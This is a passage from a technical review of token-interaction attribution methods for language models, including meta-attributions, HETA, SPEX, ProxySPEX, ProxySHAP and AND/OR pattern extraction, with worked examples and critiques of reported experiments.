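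None of the interaction leaks into the inputs' own effects, and the two directed scores add up to the Sum of Powers score for the pair. Other attribution methods divide the same interaction differently. With $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, the scores are:

| Method | $x_1$ itself | $x_2$ itself | $x_2 \to x_1$ | $x_1 \to x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
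| Meta-attribution with integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Meta-attribution with the Shapley value | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Meta-attribution with gradient times input | 1 | 0 | 9 | 18 | 28 |

The scores built on gradient times input total 28, but the function's output is 10. Gradient times input already has this problem, since its scores of 10 for $x_1$ and 18 for $x_2$ also total 28.

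### Where the direction comes from

In the table, $x_1$ seems to influence $x_2$ twice as much as the reverse under both gradient methods, but not under the Shapley value. The Möbius coefficients explain why the Shapley version is always symmetric. Each set $T$ that contains $i$ contributes $m(T)/|T|$ to the token's Shapley value, and it does so only when its other $|T| - 1$ tokens are present. The second Shapley calculation divides this contribution equally among those tokens, so

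$$M_{j\to i} = \sum_{T \supseteq \{i,j\}} \frac{m(T)}{|T|\,(|T|-1)}.$$

The directed score stays the same when $i$ and $j$ are exchanged. It is exactly half of the pair's Shapley-Taylor score, which divides $m(T)$ by $|T|(|T|-1)/2$. In the instruction that requires red, green and blue, each directed score is $6/(3 \times 2) = 1$. The Shapley value of "red" is 2, with 1 from each of the other two words and 0 from "red" itself.

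The "not bad" example is also symmetric. Each word raises the other's effect by 5, because both comparisons use the same four outputs. Any difference between the two directions must therefore come from something other than these comparisons.

With integrated gradients, the apparent direction comes from the shape of the function between the baseline and the input. The score of $x_2$ depends more on the interaction because $x_2$ is squared. If we define a new input $z = x_2^2$, then $f = x_1 + x_1z$. The outputs for all four combinations of masked and unmasked inputs stay the same, but both exponents are now 1 and the directed scores become 4.5 each, so the apparent direction disappears.

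Sundararajan and colleagues showed that an early version of layer-wise relevance propagation could give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. A meta-attribution built on such a method could therefore show a direction that reflects how the network arranges its calculations.

Defining directed scores from the masked outputs alone requires an extra rule. Baniecki and colleagues discuss bivariate Shapley values, which count the model's output only when the target token is present. For $f$, this method gives an influence of 5 from $x_1$ to $x_2$ and 4.5 from $x_2$ to $x_1$. The difference is half of what $x_1$ contributes by itself, and it would remain even if the inputs did not interact.

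An arrow from $j$ to $i$ means that masking $j$ changes the score of $i$, not that information flows from one token to the other inside the model. In the Gemma 3 prompt about a chest scan, "embolism" increases the weight of "pulmonary" even though it comes later in the text. Gemma processes text from left to right, so nothing it calculates at the position of "pulmonary" can depend on "embolism". The two words can affect each other's scores only through calculations at later positions.

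Baniecki and colleagues report that, in the other direction, removing "pulmonary" would increase the importance of "embolism". The two directed scores have opposite signs, which could not happen with the Shapley value as the base method. We can't tell from either sign whether the words have a synergistic or a redundant effect on the response.

### A transformer that adds integers

Baniecki and colleagues tested the methods on a problem with a known answer. They trained a one-layer transformer with one attention head and 760 parameters to add or subtract two integers from −9 to 9. Its error was close to zero, even on pairs it had not seen in training. They also trained it on masked inputs, so it learned to predict the average answer when tokens were missing. This avoids the usual concern that masking gives the model unfamiliar text.

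One of their examples subtracts −5 from another number. Suppose a perfect model has seen positive and negative numbers equally often, and likewise plus and minus signs. If the second number is masked, the minus sign doesn't change the model's expected answer, because the missing number averages zero. If the sign is masked, the −5 doesn't change it either, because adding and subtracting −5 are equally likely. When both are present, the answer goes up by 5, so the sign and the number have an interaction of +5 and no separate effects.

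Integrated Hessians found the interaction in the trained model but also gave the minus sign an effect of its own, which is leakage. The Shapley-based meta-attributions correctly attributed most of the score of −5 to its combination with the minus sign.

AttnLRP gave the minus sign a score of −1.61 and −5 a score with the opposite sign. The meta-attributions based on AttnLRP were +2.06 from the minus sign to −5 and −1.62 from −5 to the minus sign. They explain the AttnLRP scores well, since almost all of the −1.61 disappears when −5 is masked. But they would be seriously misleading as a measure of the joint effect on the answer, because they have opposite signs and sum to only 0.44, whereas the correct interaction for a perfect model is 5.

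### The Gemma 3 experiment

Baniecki and colleagues then applied the AttnLRP version, Meta-AttnLRP, to eight Gemma 3 models, one base and one instruction-tuned at each of four sizes (1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters). They wrote 21 prompts on subjects such as radiology, contract law, programming and film reviews. Most consist of a short instruction and a text containing an idiom, a negation or another phrase whose words depend on each other.

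The researchers averaged the AttnLRP scores for up to 100 response tokens but did not score the influence of earlier response tokens. For a prompt of $d$ tokens, they estimated the Shapley values from $32(d-1)$ sets of unmasked tokens. With 30 tokens, that is 928 sets out of about 537 million. With up to 100 response tokens per set, the estimate still takes up to 92,800 backward passes, so using gradients does not remove the computation that masking requires.

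For a question about whether a recipe suits a vegan guest, AttnLRP alone ranked "recipe", "vegan" and "butter" highest. Meta-AttnLRP paired "is" with "vegan" and "honey" with "butter". In the radiology prompt, it paired "chest" with "CT", but also the two pieces of "classify". Other pairs included "sodium" with "metal" and "system" with "prompt". Some negative scores were between two occurrences of the same word, such as "patient" or "market", which may indicate redundancy.

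The researchers also compared the scores with human labels, using prompts with two to four labelled pairs each. Recall at $K$ percent is the share of these pairs that rank among the top $K$ percent of all $d(d-1)$ directed scores. The paper presents recall only as curves, for $K$ up to 15. The researchers found no significant differences between model sizes, but base and instruction-tuned models did differ. They think this is because the base models did not understand some of the prompts. Each model's scores also explain its own response, so different scores may only reflect different responses.

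The comparison with single-token attribution is less informative than it looks. The baseline ranked each pair by $|A_i + A_j|$, the absolute value of the sum of the two AttnLRP scores. If the scores are +3 and −3, the sum is zero and the pair ranks last, even though both tokens matter a lot. Adding the absolute values would give 6 and put the pair near the top.

Baniecki and colleagues chose the signed sum because they expect single-token scores to fail on pairs that cancel. But this choice makes the baseline fail on those pairs by construction. The minus sign and −5 in the addition example had opposite AttnLRP scores, and many of the negations and idioms in the prompts may too. A comparison with $|A_i| + |A_j|$ would show how much of any advantage comes from measuring interactions and how much from opposite signs cancelling in the baseline.

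The ranking may also favour Meta-AttnLRP. A labelled pair gets the larger of its two directed scores, which is then ranked against all the individual directed scores. If the scores were random and independent, a labelled pair would reach the top 15 percent about 28 percent of the time, because either of its scores could place it there. The baseline gives both directions the same score, so the chance would be 15 percent.

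A simpler baseline that ranks neighbouring tokens first would be worth adding. Many of the labelled phrases consist of neighbouring words, such as "honey butter", "pulmonary embolism" and "not guilty". In a 30-token prompt, neighbouring tokens account for 58 of the 870 directed scores, or less than 7 percent, so this baseline would find all the neighbouring labelled pairs well before the 15 percent limit, without using a model.

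Baniecki and colleagues describe the language-model analysis as "a systematic qualitative showcase of a few prompts". They say a rigorous comparison would also have to test how well the scores predict the effect of adding and removing pairs of tokens. Their strongest quantitative evidence comes from the image tests they also used to compare masking methods. With four objects in each text, single-token methods scored 0.25 (chance level) on the two CLIP-type models, while the corresponding meta-attributions scored between 0.80 and 0.90 and existing interaction methods between 0.75 and 0.86. But these tests measure links between words and image regions, not how accurately the method finds links between two words in a prompt.

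### HETA

Using second derivatives does not by itself make a method an interaction method. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, propose a way to measure how much each token in the context contributed to the next token, $x_T$. Their score for token $i$ is

$$\text{HETA}_i = G_i\,\bigl(\beta\,C_i + \gamma\,D_i\bigr).$$

$G_i$ measures how much can flow through attention from token $i$ to the position being predicted, accounting for the size of the vectors that the attention weights multiply. $C_i$ measures curvature, using the Hessian of the log-probability of $x_T$. $D_i$ measures how much the model's predictions differ with and without token $i$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The researchers set both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 0.5.

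HETA produces one non-negative number per token. It cannot distinguish synergy from redundancy because it does not give signed scores for pairs of tokens. It measures the influence of each context token on the predicted token, not the influence of prompt tokens on each other.

The curvature term might seem to bring in interactions, and Pramanik and colleagues do describe it as capturing them. But the formula they give for estimating it uses only the part of the Hessian that belongs to a token's own embedding:

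$$C_i \approx \frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m \bigl\lVert \Pi_i H\,(\Pi_i r_k)\bigr\rVert_1.$$

Here $\Pi_i$ keeps the numbers that belong to token $i$ and sets the rest to zero, and each $r_k$ is a random vector of +1s and −1s. The estimate measures how the slope for one part of a token's embedding depends on other parts of the same embedding. It leaves out the mixed derivatives between different tokens, which would show an interaction.

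In the example $f = x_1 + x_1x_2^2$ with inputs 1 and 3, the second derivative is 0 with respect to $x_1$ and 2 with respect to $x_2$, and the mixed derivative is 6. HETA's estimate would give the two inputs curvature scores of 0 and 2 and leave out the mixed derivative. If we added a separate term $x_3^2$, $x_3$ would also score 2, although it interacts with no other input. For $x_1x_2$, which is pure interaction, both scores would be 0.

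The appendix instead defines the curvature term as the sum of the absolute values in all of a token's rows of the Hessian. This sum includes the mixed derivatives and would give $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of 6 and 8, but it doesn't show the derivatives' signs or which other token is involved. Pramanik and colleagues assume that the mixed derivatives between tokens are negligible when they argue that their scores roughly add up to the effect of the whole context.

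Their main argument for curvature is that ordinary gradients vanish where the output is flat. But the second derivative also vanishes in the flat part of a ReLU unit, and in the nearly flat part of a SoftPlus unit it is about as small as the first derivative. The masking term $D_i$ seems better suited to finding influence in these cases.

Judged as a single-token method, HETA has strong reported results. Pramanik and colleagues tested it on GPT-J-6B, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3-Medium, but only Phi-3-Medium is instruction-tuned. On a test of long-range word associations with GPT-J, HETA scored 10.3 on a measure of how well attribution scores predict changes in the output, compared with 2.05 for the best competing method.

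The results on the researchers' own dataset are harder to interpret. Each of its 2,000 texts combines an irrelevant story passage with a science passage that contains the answer to a question. The score is the attribution on the relevant tokens minus the attribution on the story. The attribution in each text is supposed to total 1, so the score cannot exceed 1, yet HETA's reported averages range from 4.25 to 5.10. The scores must be on a different scale from the one the paper defines.

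## Finding interactions in long prompts

Instruction-tuned models often answer questions about passages with hundreds of words, which have far too many possible interactions to score one by one. A prompt of $n$ words has $\binom{n}{d}$ sets of $d$ words, which grows roughly as $n^d$ when $n$ is much larger than $d$. A 100-word prompt has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 sets of three and about 75 million sets of five. Doubling its length multiplies the number of sets of five by over 30. Methods that score every set separately therefore soon become impractical. Kang and colleagues could not compute Shapley-Taylor scores within thirty minutes for their question-answering passages, even those with only 8 to 15 sentences.

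Sparsity and hierarchy make a search possible. SPEX relies on sparsity, which means that only a few of the possible interactions have a noticeable effect. Its successor, ProxySPEX, also relies on hierarchy, which means that the smaller subsets of an important set tend to matter too, so single words and pairs can lead the search to larger sets. Both methods assume that the important sets contain few words.

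*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) gives some direct evidence of sparsity, reporting that a small fraction of the interactions in language models are fairly large, while most are close to zero. An earlier algorithm, from *Learning to Understand*, used sparsity to search for Möbius coefficients. If $K$ interactions matter, it scales as $nK\log n$, far less than $n^d$. But *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) points out that its guarantees assume the interactions occur at random locations. That seems unlikely for text, where a word like "not" may take part in several. Kang and colleagues say that the algorithm fails in practice because the Möbius basis amplifies noise. SPEX therefore searches for Fourier coefficients.

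### Masks that add coefficients together

SPEX chooses masks whose outputs give sums of many Fourier coefficients, then works out which set produced each sum. This avoids testing sets one at a time.

The design starts with $b$ random groups of tokens, and each token has an even chance of joining each group. For every combination of groups, SPEX creates a prompt by masking the tokens that belong to an odd number of the chosen groups. A Fourier transform of the outputs from these $2^b$ prompts gives $2^b$ sums of coefficients, often called bins. Every possible token set falls into exactly one bin, depending on whether it contains an even or odd number of tokens from each group. Because the outputs cover only a small part of the $2^n$ masked prompts, they give the total for each bin but not the separate coefficients, an effect signal engineers call aliasing.

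Under sparsity, many bins contain just one large coefficient, and the bin's total is then close to that coefficient. To find out which set it belongs to, SPEX repeats the runs with shifts. A shift reverses the masking of certain tokens in every prompt, so it masks the visible ones and restores the masked ones. A coefficient changes sign if the shift affects an odd number of tokens in its set, and otherwise stays the same. For a shift $p$ and a bin $j$, the total is

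$$U_p(j) = \sum_{T \text{ in bin } j} (-1)^{|T \cap p|}\,\hat v(T).$$

The pattern of sign changes over many shifts identifies the set.

### Decoding four words by hand

In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", suppose that only "acting", "never", "fails" and "impress" can be masked. Only two Fourier coefficients are non-zero in this example: 2 for the pair "never" and "fails", and 1 for "impress". The output for the full sentence is then $2 + 1 = 3$. Masking "never" reverses the sign of the 2 and gives −1, and masking "fails" as well brings the output back to 3. The search has to recover the two coefficients from outputs like these.

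We can use a single group containing "acting" and "never". Each shift has two prompts, A and B, where B is A with the group's masking reversed. Half the sum of their outputs is the total for all sets with an even number of words from the group, and half the difference is the total for sets with an odd number.

| Shift | Masked in A | $v$ | Masked in B | $v$ | Even bin | Odd bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
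| none | nothing | 3 | acting, never | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| "acting" | acting | 3 | never | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| "never" | never | −1 | acting | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| "fails" | fails | −1 | acting, never, fails | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| "impress" | impress | 1 | acting, never, impress | −3 | −1 | 2 |

The odd bin changes sign for "never" and for "fails", so it contains that pair, with a coefficient of 2. The even bin changes sign only for "impress", which has a coefficient of 1. Two of the prompts appear twice in the table, so the search took 8 runs instead of the 16 needed to test every mask.

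With an unlucky group, both coefficients share a bin. If the group is "never" and "fails", it contains both words of the pair and does not contain "impress". The counts are two and zero, so both coefficients go in the even bin. The totals for the five rows are then 3, 3, −1, −1 and 1. If the bin held only one coefficient, the totals would differ only in sign, so the change in size indicates a collision.

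We already know from the first grouping that "impress" contributes 1, 1, 1, 1 and −1. Subtracting them leaves 2, 2, −2, −2 and 2, which is the pattern for "never" and "fails". SPEX repeats this across several groupings, subtracting each decoded coefficient from the other bins that contain it, which may leave a single coefficient in some of them. Kang and colleagues call this message passing, because estimates go back and forth between bins and sets until SPEX finds no new ones.

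Once SPEX has found the coefficients, it can calculate the usual indices without running the model again. With the sign convention used here, the Banzhaf interaction of a set $T$ is $2^{|T|}\hat v(T)$, which gives 8 for "never" and "fails". The Shapley value of a token is

$$\phi_i = 2\sum_{T \ni i,\ |T| \text{ odd}} \frac{\hat v(T)}{|T|}.$$

Pairs add nothing to this sum, so "never" and "fails" both have a Shapley value of zero, even though masking either word turns the review negative.

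### Using an error-correcting code

Shifting one word at a time would take 100 shifts for a 100-word prompt. SPEX uses 40, each affecting a different selection of words. Each word has a fingerprint of 40 zeros and ones that records which shifts affect it. The fingerprint of a set is the sum of its words' fingerprints, with $1 + 1$ counted as 0. If the fingerprint for "never" begins 1100 and the one for "fails" begins 1010, the pair's begins 0110.

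The fingerprints come from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code developed for digital communication. The code gives each set of up to five words a different fingerprint. SPEX recovers the set from the sign changes algebraically, without comparing them with the fingerprints of all 79 million possible sets.

Some signs will be wrong, because each bin also contains many small coefficients. The code can correct them if the number of words in the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most five, so it can correct two wrong signs for a set of three words but none for a set of five. Signs are least reliable when a bin's total is close to zero, so SPEX also tries reversing the most doubtful ones. Before accepting a set, it checks that the set belongs in the bin and that the totals closely follow the set's sign pattern.

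The usual estimate for the number of runs is

$$C \cdot 2^b \cdot t \log n,$$

where $C$ is the number of separate groupings and $t$ is the number of errors the code can correct. Kang and colleagues use $C = 3$, $b = 8$ and $t = 5$. For 100 inputs, the estimate is about 18,000 with a natural logarithm and 26,000 with a base-2 logarithm. Butler and colleagues give the figure as roughly 20,000. The experiments needed more, because a BCH code is available only in certain lengths. For 93 to 215 inputs, SPEX used three groupings of 256 prompts, each with 40 shifts and one unshifted version, for a total of 31,488 runs. At ten runs per second, that takes about 52 minutes. The total rises slowly with length, to 43,008 runs for 1,000 inputs. SPEX chooses all the masks in advance, so the runs can take place in parallel, but early results cannot guide later ones.

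Three groupings are usually enough to separate a few dozen coefficients. On question-answering passages of 64 to 127 sentences, SPEX found 73 coefficients on average. If only those 73 mattered, each would have about a 75 percent chance of being alone in its bin in a given grouping. About 1.5 percent would share a bin in all three groupings, and subtraction could still recover many of those.

### SPEX on long texts

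Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three datasets. For Sentiment, a set of 160 film reviews, they used DistilBERT, a small classifier that is not instruction-tuned. For the other two, HotpotQA and DROP, they used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 100 examples each. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and here they masked whole sentences. DROP questions involve adding, counting or sorting information in a passage, and here they masked single words. For Llama, they based $v$ on the average log-probability of the original answer.

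They compared the methods by faithfulness, measured here as the share of variation in output that each formula predicts on 10,000 new random masks. The table compares SPEX with the best method that scores words or sentences separately and with the best interaction index they could compute.

| Dataset and model | Length | SPEX | Best separate scores | Best interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
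| Sentiment, DistilBERT | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| | 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| | 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | – |
| | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| DROP, Llama | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| | 128–255 words | 0.67 | 0.43 | – |
| | 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | – |
| | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | – |
| HotpotQA, Llama | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
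| | 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| | 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

SPEX predicted the outputs better than separate scores at every length, with a lead ranging from 0.49 on short HotpotQA passages to 0.04 on some of the longer DROP passages. It had little or no advantage over interaction indices where they were practical to compute, and Faith-Banzhaf was slightly more accurate on HotpotQA passages of 16 to 63 sentences. SPEX is mainly useful because it also works on texts too long for the other interaction methods. For shorter prompts, Kang and colleagues suggest listing all the small sets and fitting their Fourier coefficients directly, which they found usually predicts outputs better than the Faith indices.

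These results support sparsity more clearly for DistilBERT than for the instruction-tuned model. For all but the shortest HotpotQA passages, the SPEX formula explained only about half to two thirds of the variation in Llama's outputs. The rest could come from many small interactions or from larger ones that SPEX failed to decode, so the short list of coefficients doesn't prove that only those interactions exist. For the longest film reviews, SPEX kept an average of 82 coefficients, fewer than one for every ten words, and left 29 percent of the variation unexplained.

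The researchers also used each method to choose the words or sentences whose removal should change the output most, then masked them in the real model's input. For texts of 32 to 63 words or sentences, SPEX chose better than all the other methods on DROP and HotpotQA, and about as well as the pairwise methods on film reviews. On longer texts, it chose better than the methods that score words or sentences separately.

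For HotpotQA, the researchers also compared the interactions with the sentences people had marked as necessary for the answer. They took the ten strongest interactions from each method and averaged the share of marked sentences in each. An interaction with two marked sentences and one unmarked one would count as 2/3. SPEX scored higher than third-order Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap for every number of runs tested, and it came close to its best score with relatively few runs. In one passage of 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences people had marked.

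The average is harder to interpret than that example. The formula gives full credit for a single marked sentence, so a high score does not require finding the marked sentences together. A perfect score is also impossible, because three sentences can form only seven non-empty sets and the measure uses ten. Finally, people mark the sentences a reader needs, which are not necessarily the ones the model used.

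Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to analyze GPT-4o mini's mistakes on a modified trolley problem, showing that the method works without access to a model's internals.

### Hierarchy

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for most uses of a large model. Butler and colleagues looked for another regularity that would reduce the number. They measured hierarchy with the direct subset rate. Let $\mathcal F_k$ be the $k$ sets with the largest Fourier coefficients, including the empty set if its coefficient is large enough. For each set $S$ in $\mathcal F_k$, remove one token at a time and let $r(S)$ be the share of the resulting subsets that are also in $\mathcal F_k$. The direct subset rate is the average of these shares:

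$$\text{DSR} = \frac1k \sum_{S \in \mathcal F_k} r(S).$$

The empty set has no subsets to check and counts as 1. In the paper's example, the four largest coefficients belong to $\emptyset$, $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$. Removing the only token from $\{1\}$ or $\{2\}$ leaves the empty set, which is on the list, so both count as 1. Removing token 3 from $\{1,3\}$ leaves $\{1\}$, which is on the list, but removing token 1 leaves $\{3\}$, which is not. The pair therefore counts as 1/2, and the direct subset rate is

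$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 + \frac12}{4} = \frac78.$$

The rate was above 80 percent for every list length tested, based on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images. The models were DistilBERT and CLIP, so this result doesn't establish hierarchy in instruction-tuned language models. To get the coefficients, the researchers ran SPEX until its formula explained more than 90 percent of the variation. SPEX did not reach that level on average for Llama in the earlier experiments.

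Single tokens also make the rate look high, because each counts as 1 whenever the empty set is on the list, whether or not it interacts with anything. If half the list were single tokens and the larger sets averaged 60 percent, the overall rate would be 80 percent. A separate rate for sets of two or more tokens would be more informative.

Butler and colleagues report two other measures. In nearly all cases, a set could be built by adding one token at a time, with every intermediate set also on the list. A stricter measure, which requires all subsets to be on the list, was lower and fell as the list grew longer.

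### ProxySPEX

ProxySPEX replaces the designed masks with random ones, keeping each token with a probability of one half. It then trains a proxy, a model that takes little compute to run, to predict the language model's output from the mask. The proxy consists of boosted decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether "not" is present and then whether "bad" is present, and ends in a number. ProxySPEX trains the trees one after another, each to correct the errors left by the earlier ones, and the sum of their numbers is the predicted output.

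Hierarchy helps because each tree is built greedily. The first split divides the prompts by a token that predicts the output by itself, and the next split within each group uses a second token that matters there. This can find a pair without trying all pairs.

The trees' Fourier coefficients are easy to calculate from the bottom up. At each test, let $L_S$ and $R_S$ be a set's coefficients in the branch where token $i$ is present and the branch where it is masked. Combining the branches gives

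$$\hat v(S) = \frac{L_S + R_S}{2}, \qquad \hat v(S \cup \{i\}) = \frac{L_S - R_S}{2}.$$

A tree that reproduces the four outputs in the "not bad" example gives the same Fourier coefficients as the full calculation. When "not" is present, the output is 1 with "bad" and −1 without it, so the constant is 0 and the coefficient for "bad" is 1. When "not" is masked, the outputs are −3 and 0, so the constant and the coefficient for "bad" are both −1.5. Combining the two branches gives −0.75 for the empty set, 0.75 for "not", −0.25 for "bad" and 1.25 for the pair.

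A tree with five levels of tests can have up to 1,024 coefficients, and ProxySPEX may use thousands of trees. Butler and colleagues therefore keep only the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough to match the full formula's accuracy on film reviews and captioned images. An optional last step adjusts the kept coefficients to fit the original outputs more closely.

### How much ProxySPEX saves

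Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX with DistilBERT on 20 film reviews of 256 to 512 words and with CLIP on 50 captioned images. They again used instruction-tuned Llama models for 50 HotpotQA passages of 64 to 128 sentences and 50 DROP passages of 256 to 512 words. The main text lists Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but the appendix lists Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for both datasets, so the size of the models is uncertain.

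The experiments used $\alpha n \log_2 n$ random masks, with $\alpha$ set to 2, 4, 6 or 8, or about 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 sentences. The main comparison was with LASSO, a regression that gives each word or sentence its own score and sets unhelpful scores to zero. ProxySPEX predicted outputs about 15 to 25 percent better than LASSO on average, and the gap widened with more runs. LASSO stopped improving as runs were added, presumably because separate scores cannot represent interactions.

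SPEX matched LASSO only at the larger run counts, so it is a risky choice when runs are scarce. Kang and colleagues reported that SPEX often did better than separate scores even with few runs, but their smaller designs still followed the BCH code and covered a different range of lengths.

With $8n\log_2 n$ runs, ProxySPEX also chose more influential words and sentences to remove than LASSO did on every dataset. Its choices changed the output over 20 percent more than those of methods that score each word or sentence separately. The effect of each removal depends on what else is removed, so Butler and colleagues used an optimization program to find the best combination from the short Fourier formula.

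The often-repeated claim that ProxySPEX needs a tenth as many runs as SPEX comes from experiments on film reviews and captioned images. Total time fell only by about a factor of three with DistilBERT and five with the larger CLIP model, because training the trees also takes time. The time savings should come closer to a factor of ten for a language model whose runs take much longer, if its interactions have the same hierarchy, but Butler and colleagues did not measure this for Llama.

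Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) add in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that both methods are now available in the shapiq library. The same calculation works when the units are training examples or attention heads.

### ProxySHAP and later estimators

ProxySPEX calculates interactions for the trees, so they will be wrong wherever the trees misrepresent the language model. Discarding small Fourier coefficients adds another error. Thies and colleagues address both problems in ProxySHAP.

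The method calculates the chosen index directly from the trees, without first listing Fourier coefficients. Each path through a tree ends in a number that applies when certain tokens are present and others are masked. If a path requires "never" to be present and "fails" to be masked, and ends in 2, it contributes 2 to the Möbius coefficient of "never" and −2 to that of the pair. Adding the contributions of all paths gives exact interactions for the proxy. The time for each interaction grows with the number of nodes in the trees, while the time for the Fourier calculation can grow exponentially with their depth. In most comparisons, the direct calculation was from 2 to more than 10,000 times faster.

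The optional SHAP-IQ correction for the trees' errors makes the result exact once all $2^n$ outputs are available. But for Shapley interactions of order $k \geq 2$, the bound on the correction's variance grows as $n^{k-1}$ divided by the number of runs. With 30 or more inputs, Thies and colleagues recommend the correction only when the number of runs is much larger than $n^{k-1}$. For sets of three words in a 100-word prompt, that means far more than 10,000 runs.

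In tests with 35,000 runs, the correction still improved estimates of pairwise Shapley interactions with 90 inputs, but it stopped helping with pairwise Banzhaf interactions at around 35. The Banzhaf variance grows more slowly with length but starts higher, so for pairs its advantage appears only above about 256 inputs. For three-way Shapley interactions, the correction made results worse with more than 30 inputs. Long prompts are usually better analyzed without the correction.

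ProxySHAP's accuracy lead over ProxySPEX is weak evidence about long prompts, because the language test used DistilBERT on film reviews with only 14 inputs each. The tests with more than 1,000 inputs used tabular data and boosted-tree models, which should be unusually easy for a tree-based proxy to copy. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and report good results for other kinds of models, including CLIP with 60 to 72 inputs. They ran ProxySPEX with standard tree settings instead of its usual tuned ones, so some of the gap may reflect that choice.

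ProxySHAP's performance also depends on its settings. With many inputs and few runs, 2,000 three-level trees worked better than the standard 100 six-level trees. But each path in a three-level tree tests at most three tokens, so this proxy cannot contain a four-way interaction.

More recent estimators focus on single-token scores. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) uses ProxySPEX to find important Fourier coefficients, then fits only those for sets with an odd number of tokens, since even-sized sets do not affect Shapley values. It is more accurate than earlier estimators but discards token pairs. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* reduces the number of runs needed to estimate leave-one-out scores for a long context. Neither method replaces SPEX or ProxySPEX for finding interactions.

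### When the search fails

SPEX depends on most bins having at most one large coefficient. If 1,000 sets had coefficients of similar size, each of the 256 bins would contain about four of them. SPEX would then have few single-coefficient bins to decode first, and subtracting those coefficients from other bins would not separate the rest. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail without sparsity. More groups would create more bins, but each additional group doubles the number of runs.

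ProxySPEX has more trouble finding a sparse interaction that has no lower-order traces, such as the one in the four-word example. Masking "never" lowers the output by 4 if "fails" is present and raises it by 4 if "fails" is masked, so its average effect over random masks is zero. The same is true of "fails". Splitting on either word first therefore doesn't improve a greedy tree's fit. With four words, the tree may still split on one of them by chance, but this is much less likely with 400. SPEX can decode the pair without using any single-word effects.

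Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness in a simulation with ten random five-token interactions and no effects from smaller sets. Boosted trees performed poorly, although they had outperformed random forests, neural networks and LASSO when the simulated interactions were hierarchical. Real text will rarely be this extreme, but negations that cancel each other come close.

Conditions that require many words are difficult for both methods. In the instruction that requires red, green and blue, each word has a measurable effect on its own. The average output is 1.5 when "red" is present and 0 when it is masked, so a tree can start by splitting on "red". If the condition required ten words, only one random mask in 1,024 would keep them all, and about five of ProxySPEX's 5,300 masked prompts would satisfy the condition. SPEX would have to recover 1,024 equally small coefficients, many for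 sets larger than its code can reliably decode.

The omission might barely lower the faithfulness score. A ten-word condition that adds 6 points to the output for the original prompt adds only about 0.035 to the variance of the outputs under random masking. If the total variance is 4, a formula that omits the condition could still explain more than 99 percent of the variance.

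## Interaction patterns in base and instruction-tuned models

For a prompt of about a dozen words, researchers can run the model on every masked version, so they don't need to search for interactions. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has built a research programme on this approach. The group describes a model's output on one prompt as a sum of AND and OR patterns, and treats the large ones as the model's inference steps. In *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) applied the method to OPT-1.3b, an early open language model, scoring the log-odds of the next word. Later studies compare base models with tuned ones, and one examines legal judgments.

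### The universal matching theorem

The programme rests on a theorem about exact reconstruction. For every set $T$ of unmasked words,

$$v(T) = v(\emptyset) + \sum_{\emptyset \neq S \subseteq T} I_{\text{AND}}(S) + \sum_{S \cap T \neq \emptyset} I_{\text{OR}}(S).$$

The output equals its value when every word is masked, plus the effects of every AND pattern whose words are all present and every OR pattern with at least one word present. Qin and colleagues cite this theorem as a guarantee that the patterns faithfully represent a model's internal logic.

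The theorem holds for any table of numbers. Suppose the outputs for a two-word prompt are the first four digits of π, with 3 for neither word, 1 for the first word alone, 4 for the second alone and 1 for both. The AND coefficients are then 3 for the empty set, −2 for the first word, 1 for the second and −1 for the pair, and they reproduce all four outputs. The match is always exact because each set of words has its own coefficient. An untrained network would pass the same test, so an exact match is no evidence about how a model works.

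Sparsity is an empirical claim, since a table of random numbers would need nearly all of its coefficients to describe it fully. If a few dozen patterns are enough to describe a language model's outputs, those outputs have structure that random numbers lack.

### Extracting a short description

The extraction procedure uses Li and Zhang's split of each output into an AND part and an OR part,

$$v_{\text{AND}}(T) = \tfrac12 v(T) + \gamma_T, \qquad v_{\text{OR}}(T) = \tfrac12 v(T) - \gamma_T,$$

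and chooses the numbers $\gamma_T$ that give the description the smallest total size, meaning the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

Li and Zhang also let each output change slightly if this shortens the description. They suggest limiting the change to 5 percent of the difference between $v(N)$ and $v(\emptyset)$.

The shortest description may not be unique. The "not bad" example has two that are equally short:

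| | "not" | "bad" | "not" AND "bad" | "not" OR "bad" | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first description | 0 | −2 | +4 | −1 | 7 |
| second description | +2 | 0 | +2 | −3 | 7 |

Both reproduce the four outputs, as does any mixture of the two. The AND pattern has a strength of 4 in one and 2 in the other, and the result depends on where the optimization starts and stops. A study that compares pattern strengths across prompts or models should check that such ties do not affect its results.

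### When patterns are sparse

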